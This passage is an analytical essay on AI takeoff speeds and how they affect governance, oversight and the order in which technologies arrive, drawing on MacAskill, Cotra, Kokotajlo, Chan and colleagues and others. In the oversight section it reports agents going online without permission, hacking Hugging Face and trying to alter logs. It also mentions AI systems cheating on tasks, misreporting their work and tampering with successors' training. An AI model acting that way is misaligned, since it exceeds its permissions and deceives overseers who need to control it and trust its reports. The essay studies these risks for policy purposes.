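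AI could widen the gap between technology and institutions well beyond anything in these cases. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine that all the discoveries, inventions and political changes of 1925–2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. On that timeline, the first bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Second World War lasts around seven months. The United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear within eight months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

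MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technology would speed up while people and many institutional schedules would not. If everything sped up equally, including thought and conversation, history would take the same course in less time. In a second version of the thought experiment, technology keeps its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Officials would have to understand each invention, argue about it and agree on rules in a tenth of the time they actually had.

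The 31-hour Cuban Missile Crisis is only an illustration, since Soviet ships would still have needed days to reach Cuba. The history of nuclear arms control is a more literal example. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after the first bomb test. If weapons technology had advanced ten times as fast while diplomats worked at their usual pace, governments would have faced 230 years' worth of new weapons by the time the treaty opened.

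MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They point out that the computing power used to train leading models, adjusted for better algorithms, grows more than tenfold a year, so it grew more than a thousandfold between the EU AI Act's proposal and its publication. They expect progress to speed up far more in mathematics and computer science than in fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. Regulators would therefore have more time in some areas than in others. Very capable AI advisers might improve decisions, but people would still have to take in the advice and act on it.

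### Time compression and loss of control

Sandberg explains why an institution that responds slowly may also respond wrongly. Controlling anything, from a steam engine to a market, means observing it and correcting it. A controller that reacts too slowly works from old information and overcorrects, like a novice steering a boat. If the thing it controls changes faster still, the controller loses track of it, sometimes with disastrous results. A legislature that regulates last year's AI could overcorrect by burdening systems that turned out to be harmless, or lose track and miss the ones that matter.

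The same reasoning suggests some remedies. An empire can lose a province if rebels entrench themselves before the army arrives from the capital, and one solution is to let local governors act on their own authority. Similarly, China produced its generative AI rules quickly because officials did not have to wait for a new statute. Stock exchanges go further and use circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when some measure crosses a limit. Circuit breakers work at machine speed, but Sandberg warns that they stop the events their designers anticipated and may let others through, which can create a false sense of security.

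Takeoff speed determines which remedies can work. If takeoff lasts minutes or days, human decisions come too late to matter. If it lasts months, officials have time to carry out plans that they prepared beforehand and can start at once, but they may not have time to develop new ones. Careful deliberation is possible only if takeoff is slower than that.

### Covid-19 and nuclear weapons as analogies

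Some people who study AI risk see the Covid-19 pandemic as evidence that institutions fail even when warned. Epidemiologists had expected a pandemic for decades, and Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. But the United States could do little testing for most of February because the official test kits were faulty and federal rules kept other laboratories from using their own. On this view, AI regulators would also follow familiar procedures when the problem required different ones. Countries such as New Zealand and Singapore did respond early, but good responses in some countries would help less if a single careless AI developer could cause a global disaster.

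Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies that in a slow takeoff, institutions might well adopt terrible policies at first, but they could notice their mistakes and fix them. Shah also doubts that people who work on AI governance full time would be as irrational as the critics make the pandemic regulators sound.

The pandemic itself gives this reply some support. Britain authorised a vaccine in December 2020, less than eleven months after scientists had the virus's genome, because companies overlapped their trials and regulators reviewed results as they came in. A longer takeoff would allow more correction. The EU took almost two years to amend the AI Act after publishing it. At that rate, institutions would have time for about five rounds of correction during a ten-year takeoff, but could not finish one round during a one-year takeoff.

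*A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* draws a bleaker lesson from nuclear weapons, which it treats as a kind of slow takeoff. The first bombs weighed tons and needed vulnerable aircraft to carry them, and light warheads on long-range missiles took years to develop. Leaders had settled physics, expert advice and the destruction of two cities as evidence of the danger, yet the paper argues that they took no meaningful preventive action. It expects politicians to fail with AI too, because AI is harder to understand, has more civilian uses and may give no comparably clear warning.

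Governments did take some meaningful action to control nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections probably deserve some of the credit. Governments did much worse at restraining countries that already had the bomb, whose combined arsenals reached roughly 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. If AI follows the same pattern, keeping new competitors out would be easier than slowing a race between the leaders.

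Nuclear weapons were also easier to control because weapons-grade uranium and plutonium are difficult to make. Training the most powerful AI similarly depends on scarce chips from a few very expensive factories, so governments have something to inspect. But a finished model is a file that a thief can copy, and governments could not recover the copies through a treaty.

### Amodei's case for faster policy

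In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued that governments had fallen dangerously behind AI. Within four years, AI had gone from barely writing a sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at leading AI companies, whereas Congress can take several years to act on anything. Amodei welcomed policymakers' growing interest but thought their early measures were at least a year behind the technology.

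The essay also explains why Anthropic had not asked for strict rules sooner. It cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and hard to manage once they are obvious. Rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have created a lot of paperwork and missed the real dangers, so the company supported disclosure laws. By mid-2026, after AI had shown serious hacking ability, Amodei wanted binding rules modelled on aviation safety. Independent testers would check powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed.

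Amodei has an interest in the outcome. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing, and noted that its proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. The European and American records show that legislation is slow, whether or not one trusts Anthropic. It is harder to check the claim that AI could equal "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" after only another year or two of progress, because AI companies hold much of the best evidence.

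Amodei's proposal also fits poorly with its own premise, because it leaves tougher measures until more serious dangers emerge. That is safe only if the time between clear evidence and serious harm is longer than the time it takes to legislate. Giving an agency powers in advance would partly solve this. American aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, in March 2019, without needing a new law. But Amodei would limit the power to block models to the four listed risks, to protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The government would therefore need a new law from Congress to block models over any other kind of danger.

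## Does a slower takeoff make AI easier to govern?

A longer takeoff gives governments more time to respond, but it also gives more companies and countries time to build powerful AI. Most writers on the subject still think slower is safer. The main arguments for this view predate modern language models, and the evidence from 2026 supports some of them better than others.

### The 2014 case for a slow takeoff

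People who work on AI safety before takeoff have to guess what form powerful AI will take, so some of their work will turn out to be irrelevant. In a 2014 essay, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that a slow takeoff would let researchers study systems close to the dangerous ones, which could make their work several times as valuable. Far more people would also work on safety once AI looked like an imminent problem. Public support for that work could match or exceed support for action on climate change, and the total amount of work might grow by a factor of hundreds.

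Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expected a slow takeoff to spread power more evenly, because companies would license their AI to many customers and competitors would have time to catch up. They were unsure whether a multipolar outcome would be good overall, but it would stay closer to the existing balance of power and make the world depend less on any one AI behaving well.

The multiples are guesses, but concern about AI has spread much as the essay predicted. In September 2026, amid calls from industry and government for a pause, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026).

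The argument about the amount of safety work is weaker than it was in 2014, because AI can now do some of that work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which AI systems working on their own beat human experts on an AI safety research problem. If AI did most safety research, a short takeoff could still include a lot of it. But people would have to check the results, and nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI.

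Forethought's comparison of feedback loops gives some support to the claim that a faster takeoff concentrates power, because the slower loops involve more countries. If only software improves itself, power goes mainly to the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If progress also depends on better chip technology, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands probably share that power. If it depends on building factories as well, China and the Gulf states may too. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues add that rapid change might give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions.

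### Why prepare for a fast takeoff anyway?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted people to push for a slow takeoff, but they advised safety researchers to prepare mainly for a fast one, because an extra researcher makes more difference when fewer others are working. If every doubling of safety work helps by the same amount, and a slow takeoff attracts 100 times as much work, then one extra researcher contributes 100 times as much in a fast takeoff. Even if a slow takeoff is nine times as likely, preparing for the fast one is worth about 11 times as much. The calculation doesn't hold if no amount of preparation would help in a fast takeoff.

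This advice doesn't apply to decisions that could change takeoff speed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain and would probably be hard to understand. Anyone who assumed a fast takeoff would oppose it for that reason. But an AI that is hard to understand may also be bad at improving itself, which makes a fast takeoff less likely, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought it might be the better choice.

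Takeoff speed also affects who does the safety work. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that in a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it was beforehand, so people who were already worried have to do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems appear first in weaker commercial systems, and companies work on them to make their products work. Shlegeris expected companies to adopt simple versions of several safety methods without prompting, such as using existing models to help evaluate new ones. On this view, the people most worried about catastrophe should look for problems industry will neglect.

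According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems in late 2026 sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so companies have commercial reasons to fix these faults. If superintelligence arrived within a year, however, companies would have little time to fix them, and much stronger systems might have different faults.

### More developers over more years

The most direct argument against a slow takeoff is that it gives more developers the chance to cause a disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that a fast takeoff involves one developer and a 20% risk of catastrophe, while a slow takeoff lasts ten years and involves ten developers, each of which starts with a 1% annual risk of causing a catastrophe.

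| Yearly risk per developer | Total risk over ten years |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% |
| Halves every two years | 28% |
| Halves every year | 18% |

The slow takeoff is safer only if the risk halves every year. The extra time therefore has to make each developer safer quickly enough to offset the larger number of developers and the longer exposure.

Rules can achieve this only if they reach everyone with dangerous AI. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that the best openly available models were four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persisted, a three-month takeoff would end before the public could download anything comparable. In a ten-year takeoff, the public would be only four months behind throughout, and rules for the leading companies would miss most people with powerful AI. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* concedes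 that a slow takeoff probably means more actors, but suggests that starting early would help because the leading developers are still few, Western and relatively cautious. That is less reassuring when open models are only four months behind.

Safe AI might also have to compete with unsafe AI. If takeoff is fast and the first superintelligence is safe, it only has to be better than people at preventing others from building an unsafe one. In a slow takeoff, unsafe systems may already be in use, and safety measures may put careful developers at a disadvantage. Suppose a careful company has a six-month lead, but its precautions slow it down by 10%. It would easily win a one-month race, but in a ten-year race its rival would overtake it after five years. A slow takeoff also gives regulators time to prevent this by imposing the same precautions on both companies, so the objection is strong mainly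 where a country or company can escape the rules.

### Small steps and familiar dangers

Gradual progress can also make dangerous decisions look routine. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a paper from the AI governance institute GovAI, notes that AI companies increasingly judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning how much risk it adds to some baseline. If the baseline is whatever is already on the market, it rises with every release. After ten releases, each 10% riskier than the last, AI would be about 2.6 times as risky, even though no single release looked alarming. A regulator can avoid this by comparing every model with the same fixed limit.

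In a slower takeoff, people may get used to the danger, and that is hard to prevent. For example, after the Space Shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had damaged a rubber seal in a booster rocket. Later flights had similar damage but returned safely, and managers came to treat it as acceptable. In January 1986 a seal failed completely and the Challenger broke up, killing seven astronauts. If AI becomes steadily more powerful without causing a catastrophe, people may likewise conclude that the warnings were exaggerated. By then many businesses would depend on AI, which would make stopping it expensive.

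So far, a visible accident has made American politicians more concerned about AI. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill that month to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, citing the hack as a reason, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. But this was a single, surprising incident, so it is weak evidence about how people would react after many similar ones.

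### Is a sudden threshold easier to regulate?

A sudden danger may get more scrutiny than a gradual one because people know which step to examine before they take it. In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb considered whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations and judged it extremely unlikely well before the first test. Before the Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, CERN, the laboratory that runs it, asked physicists to examine fears that it might create black holes or other dangerous objects, and they found no basis for these fears.

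However, both answers were reassuring, so we can't tell from these cases whether either project would have stopped if the answer had been unclear. Scientists connected with the projects did much of the checking, and no outside regulator took part in the bomb project because it was secret. The physicists could also rely on well-tested theories, while AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what a new model will do.

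AI may not have a recognisable threshold either. Anthropic wrote one down for accelerating research, but Cotra thought METR's evidence showed that the company had crossed it, and the company did not yet agree.

Governments can create clear thresholds even when a technology develops gradually. Evidence about a drug builds up over years of trials, but nobody may sell it until a regulator approves it. In a slow takeoff, licensing AI models would likewise give officials a definite step to examine and enough time to do so. A sudden threshold would then lose much of its advantage.

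### Can one actor still pull ahead in a slow takeoff?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) challenges the idea that slow takeoff keeps power evenly spread. He assumes a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Since industrialisation, a 30-year lead in technology has often been enough to defeat the rest of the world. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the lead required shrinks to between three years and about four months. Leads of that length are fairly common in the technology industry.

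A company could keep such a lead without inventing more than everyone else combined, because it would use all the ideas other companies published and keep its own ideas secret. Spies might steal some of the secret ideas, but the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the Americans. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a takeoff at 30% or more.

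Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A lead measured in time shrinks when everyone speeds up. Suppose companies discover 10 important ideas a year and the leader has 10 secret ones, which puts it a year ahead. If progress becomes ten times as fast, rivals can find those 10 ideas in about five weeks. The leader would then need 100 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

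How much the lead shrinks depends on where the acceleration comes from. Kokotajlo compares the companies to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. Both accelerate, so the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. The same happens if every company relies entirely on its own ideas. If a strong wind provides 90% of the acceleration for both cars, the gap in seconds becomes much smaller. Published research is like the wind because it helps every company.

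By late 2026, leading companies were using their own AI to speed up their research and publishing little about how they did it. This speeds up their own research more than their rivals', so leads may last longer than Kokotajlo's correction implies. Even with that correction, Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead to take control. It wouldn't necessarily need to win a war, since it might gain control of its own government through lobbying and manipulation.

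*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a country with a strong lead would have room to slow down during the most dangerous period. But the same lead might let it dominate other countries, and rivals would have to trust its promises not to. Secrecy makes those promises harder to believe. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an August 2026 interview, Kokotajlo now wants development to be transparent and slow, taking roughly a decade.

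### What an intelligence explosion does to oversight

Chan and colleagues, in a paper led by GovAI, give the most detailed account of how a fast takeoff would weaken human control. The co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that the paper's proposed rules would cover. They estimate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of fully automating AI research, unless a shortage of computing power or another bottleneck slowed it. The EU took seven months to approve its 2026 amendment to the AI Act. At ten times the present pace, AI would make almost six years' worth of progress in that time.

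Companies might struggle to keep up too. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. If 5,000 employees did nothing but check that work, they would each have about seven seconds to review one AI researcher's daily output. The company could let other AI systems do most of the checking, but those systems might make the same mistakes or share the same hidden aims.

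People would also lose the skills they need for oversight, because they would no longer do the research themselves. A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its developers' goals, could then tamper with its successors' training so that they shared its goals. The Hugging Face incident shows that AI can already get around weaker controls. OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents hacking tests to complete separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face for private information and tried to alter the records of their actions. OpenAI eventually found out, but a faster and more capable group might do far more before anybody noticed.

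The danger extends to governments themselves. Courts, legislatures and rival agencies can restrain a leader partly because nobody involved can vastly outthink the others, and partly because the leader needs many people to carry out orders. Someone with privileged access to superintelligence could outthink the rest, and a leader would need fewer people to cooperate if AI ran important parts of the state.

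Chan and colleagues acknowledge that events could be less dramatic. AI might become superhuman at hacking and mathematics long before it is superhuman at everything, and scientific experiments and supply chains might slow its effects on the physical world. AI could also speed up safety research. But these possibilities mostly describe a slower takeoff, so they help less with governing a fast one.

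### Governing a fast takeoff

Normal policymaking would be too slow for an intelligence explosion, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. A fast takeoff would make supervision easier than a slow one if it ended before others could catch up, because the government would only have to oversee a handful of companies and their data centres.

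To govern AI development, a government would have to know what was happening inside AI companies. Companies use their best models internally first, and Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover this or don't specify what to measure. They suggest that companies report how much research AI does and how fast it is progressing, and that auditors work inside the companies, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. Officials could also limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period and prepare to pause particular research in a data centre. Chan and colleagues also recommend war games so that officials can practise these decisions.

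The United States had parts of such a system by December 2026. State disclosure laws already cover incident reports as well as safety plans, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Trump administration had introduced a de facto licensing system for AI models but hadn't published its framework by mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force gave leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also describes three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

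Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That could be too late in a fast takeoff, because a company might use the model to build several better ones before it released anything. Regulators would have to examine models before companies used them for their own AI research.

It is also difficult to decide what should trigger an emergency power. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticises proposals for AI kill switches because they leave unclear who would use the switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. A law could settle these questions in advance, for instance by requiring a 30-day halt to automated research if independent auditors found that a company's pace of progress had doubled. But METR's analyses of Anthropic's acceleration gave figures from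 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, so the choice of method could decide whether the halt happened. The law would have to specify the method too, and a company could then try to stay below the threshold on that measure.

Governments can abuse emergency powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except its favourite. A secret licensing framework makes this easier to do, but it would be harder if the powers had a published trigger and a time limit.

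### When is slower easier?

A slower takeoff makes AI easier to govern when dangers become visible early, some institution has the power to act on them, and rules reach new developers about as fast as those developers appear. The coronavirus pandemic showed that none of these conditions is guaranteed. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna doubted that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions became more competent first.

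The timing of the extra months also matters. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* places the most useful period after companies deploy very powerful systems but before AGI, because governments often regulate in response to products already in use. Those months help much less if companies keep their strongest systems internal. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, outsiders then see little of what AI can do until companies deploy it. An extra year from December 2026 would give Congress time to pass one of its three proposals and hire inspectors, but those inspectors would need access to unreleased models to be of much use.

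## Why would takeoff speed change which technologies come first?

A fast takeoff needs little besides computers and the research that AI does with them, so it could be over before engineers build much that is new. A slow takeoff probably needs more chips, power plants, robots and factories, and building them advances the physical technology behind many weapons and sensors. More of the dangerous tools would therefore arrive before superintelligence in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, where most would arrive afterward.

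### Software first or machines first

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra contrasts two views of takeoff. On the fast view, AI's abilities climb steeply but smoothly for months while physical technology barely changes. The first superintelligence appears in a world whose weapons, factories and cameras are much the same as a year earlier. It then quickly develops molecular nanotechnology, computer emulations of whole human brains and spacecraft that travel at close to the speed of light, so inventions that would normally be decades apart arrive almost together.

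On the slow view, progress keeps accelerating only if all three feedback loops described earlier are running, which Forethought calls a full-stack intelligence explosion. This requires robots, mining equipment and power plants, all of which have other uses. A robot that can assemble machinery in a chip factory can probably assemble drones too, and cheap sensors developed for factories can also monitor streets.

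Even in Cotra's slow takeoff, the world becomes unrecognisable within years of science being automated. Cotra thinks the benefit of slowing down would be a year or two to absorb technology from 2100 before dealing with technology from 2200. If the sceptics are right and there is no takeoff, dangerous technologies will probably arrive in much the same order as they would have without AI.

### The world just before AGI

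Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2021 about how much AI would change the physical world before AGI. Christiano expected weaker AI to transform it first. Yudkowsky asked what AI could revolutionise without being powerful enough to overthrow governments (Yudkowsky and Christiano). Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, as well as computers and everything else that goes into a data centre. Some governments might refuse to let companies build these things, but he thought it unlikely that all would.

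Christiano also expected investors to pay for much of this before the profits came in. By his rough estimate, the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected spending to reach trillions before AGI. Steel output would probably not rise, because new manufacturing capacity would go into computers. So even in Christiano's version, physical technology advances unevenly, with chips and power equipment ahead of products that AI companies have little reason to buy.

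Yudkowsky expected rules to block much of this. In his view, regulation accounts for most of the cost of aircraft and medical technology, and the law forbids much of the housing that people want. Small improvements therefore make little difference, and an invention has to be clever enough to get round the rules, as Bitcoin did after American authorities prosecuted e-gold, an earlier digital currency. In his scenario, the company that ends the world could have used the same AI to make a true self-driving car, but regulators would have approved the car a few years too late. Nanotechnology also arrives abruptly, after the AI that develops it has improved itself enormously. AI from six months earlier could not have got 95% of the way there.

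Yudkowsky's main evidence, in the opening part of Yudkowsky and Christiano, is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but less than 10% of humanity's effect on the environment. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for anything like scientific ability, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can. If one AI could improve itself explosively in a day, Christiano would expect an AI from years earlier to have done so in a month.

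The two disagreed less than this suggests. Christiano thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people at first refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or could not for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Events since then support parts of both views. Investment grew much as Christiano expected. By 2025 the largest American technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres. But world output was still growing at about its usual rate in 2026, when AI already led roughly a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives by mid-2028, as the AI Futures Project's simple extrapolations suggest, most of the industries on Christiano's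 list will have had little time to change first, since even a new chip factory takes years to build.

Yudkowsky's point about regulation applies to some technologies more than others. A company needs approval to sell a vaccine, but someone building an illegal weapon does not seek approval. If AI speeds up design while the rules stay the same, it will hasten the arrival of illegal weapons more than that of lawful products, including products that would protect people from those weapons.

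### Why some technologies speed up more than others

AI speeds up thinking more than it speeds up anything else, so it can change which of two inventions comes first even if it speeds up both. Suppose that, without AI, a vaccine would take six years (one of thinking and five of trials) and a hacking tool would take ten (nine of thinking and one of testing). If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the vaccine takes 5.1 years and the hacking tool takes 1.9, so the hacking tool now comes first.

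How soon a technology arrives depends as much on the time it takes to check ideas as on the time it takes to have them. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedical research with mathematics. Computers can check proposed solutions to many mathematical problems at almost no cost, often as soon as another program produces them. AI systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidate solutions have therefore made progress on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedical research, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

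This difference was already visible in 2026. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had shifted in the past two years towards later steps, such as physical experiments, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Hall, 2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the savings checking the AI's output.

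The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users, so the typical scientist may save less time than the respondents reported. But records of how scientists use AI are consistent with the survey. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages that academic scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use.

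More laboratories would shorten the backlog by running many tests at once, but they would not shorten a test that takes a year. Robots can reduce the cost of tests and the waiting between them. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes machines that run experiments around the clock, in work ranging from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. However, James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated research systems, told Hall that most of the experiments machines can take over are in chemistry. Animal experiments are much harder to automate, and automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

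Some technologies depend less on research than on materials and factories. More than 90% of the Manhattan Project's spending went on building plants and producing uranium and plutonium, and less than 10% on developing and making the weapons. An AI that designed the bomb for free would have saved little of that money, unless it also found an easier way to make the materials. A computer virus needs no such plants, so an AI that could do the design work would immediately shorten the time needed to create one.

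Tacit skill, which people learn by doing a job and may be unable to write down, is another obstacle. Until 1989 an American plant made Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads. When engineers repeated the old process in the 2000s, they got a material with the wrong properties. They eventually discovered that the original had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern purification removed. The earlier workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so an AI could not have learned this from their records. An AI might have found the cause sooner, but somebody would still have had to make and test new batches.

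Takeoff speed determines how many of these obstacles disappear before superintelligence arrives. In a fast takeoff, thinking becomes abundant while laboratories, mines and factories stay as they were, so only technologies that can be developed almost entirely by thinking can arrive before superintelligence. In a slow takeoff, robots have time to run more of the experiments and build more of the factories, so many other technologies can also come first.

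### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a technology explosion, a large and lasting increase in the speed of technological progress. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort grows about 25-fold. AI research effort grows this fast because the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before at the same level of ability. Once AI contributes as much research as people do, total research effort would grow at nearly the AI rate.

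Ten times as much progress takes far more than ten times as much effort, because ideas become harder to find and people working on the same problem in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. After allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years, or roughly double every year, to produce a century of progress in that time. They round this up and allow another factor of ten for experiments and equipment, which raises the requirement to 10,000-fold. Even in their conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped growing and AI does not accelerate its own software, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

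The weak point in MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is the factor of ten, which they assume rather than measure. If a field needs ten year-long experiments, each depending on the results of the last, those experiments will fill a decade however much thinking AI does, leaving no time for anything else. They reply that laboratories could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human research on choosing the most informative experiments. AI could also reanalyse old data, and simulations could replace some physical tests in fields such as materials science and robotics. Until robots are good enough, people could move into laboratory jobs and carry out experiments that AI has planned.

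MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that a century of overall progress does not require a century of progress in every field. They argue that enough progress in mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology could make up the total even if medicine and high-energy physics did not advance. This makes their estimate more believable but less useful for predicting the order in which technologies arrive. An average of 100 years could include 300 years of progress in mathematics and three in metallurgy, in which case a weapon that depended on better alloys would be only three years closer.

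Fields that depend on physical work would catch up during what MacAskill and Moorhouse call an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories that build more robots. In early 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, but they expected rapid improvement. They also expected costs to fall as production grew, as happened with solar panels, which have become more than 200 times cheaper per watt since 1976. People would have to help build the first capable robots, so this growth would start gradually. A slow takeoff leaves time for much of this growth before superintelligence, while a fast one leaves almost none.

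### An illustrative timeline

An example with invented numbers shows how much the order can change. Suppose a cheap weapon needs ten years of progress at the old human pace, and molecular nanotechnology needs 60. In the slow case, technology advances at five times the old pace for ten years, then superintelligence arrives and raises that to 50 times. In the fast case, technology advances at 1.5 times the old pace for one year, then superintelligence raises that to 100 times.

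In the slow case, the world makes 50 years of progress before superintelligence. The weapon needs only ten years of progress, so it arrives in year 2. Nanotechnology needs another ten years of progress after superintelligence arrives, which takes a fifth of a year. In the fast case, the world makes only a year and a half of progress before superintelligence. The weapon then needs another 8.5 years of progress, which takes about a month at the new pace, and nanotechnology needs another 58.5, which takes seven months.

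| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap weapon | Year 2 | Month 13 |
| Superintelligence | Year 10 | Month 12 |
| Nanotechnology | Year 10.2 | Month 19 |
| Between weapon and superintelligence | Eight years, weapon first | One month, superintelligence first |
| From superintelligence to nanotechnology | Ten weeks | Seven months |

A technology arrives before superintelligence if the progress it needs is less than the early pace multiplied by the length of the takeoff. This comes to 50 years of progress in the slow case and 1.5 in the fast one, so any technology that needs between 1.5 and 50 years of progress arrives before superintelligence in the slow case and after it in the fast one. A weapon that needs only one year of progress arrives before superintelligence in both cases. Nanotechnology arrives after it in both, though only narrowly in the slow case. If the early pace there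 were seven years of progress per year instead of five, nanotechnology would arrive in year 8.6, before superintelligence.

In the slow case, the weapon arrives eight years before superintelligence, which gives institutions slightly more time than the EU needs to go from proposing the AI Act to applying its last rules. In the fast case, superintelligence comes first and the weapon follows a month later, which is less than the 45 days Congress took to pass the Patriot Act. Nanotechnology arrives six months after the weapon, which is less time than the EU needed to amend an existing law.

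However, a slow takeoff can shorten some intervals. In the slow case, engineers have already done five-sixths of the work on nanotechnology when superintelligence arrives, so nanotechnology follows within ten weeks, compared with seven months in the fast case. A government would therefore have less time after the slow takeoff to deal with superintelligence before it had to deal with nanotechnology. The weapon still arrives eleven months earlier in the fast case, even though it comes after superintelligence.

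Takeoffs close to either of these lengths are plausible. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* put the chance of a takeoff in less than a year at about 15%, and in less than five years at about 60%, on the 20%-to-100% measure of capability. METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic came later and makes the shorter lengths more likely. Physical technology could still advance more slowly than these odds suggest, because they cover AI's capability but not its impact.

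### One weapon can get ahead of the rest

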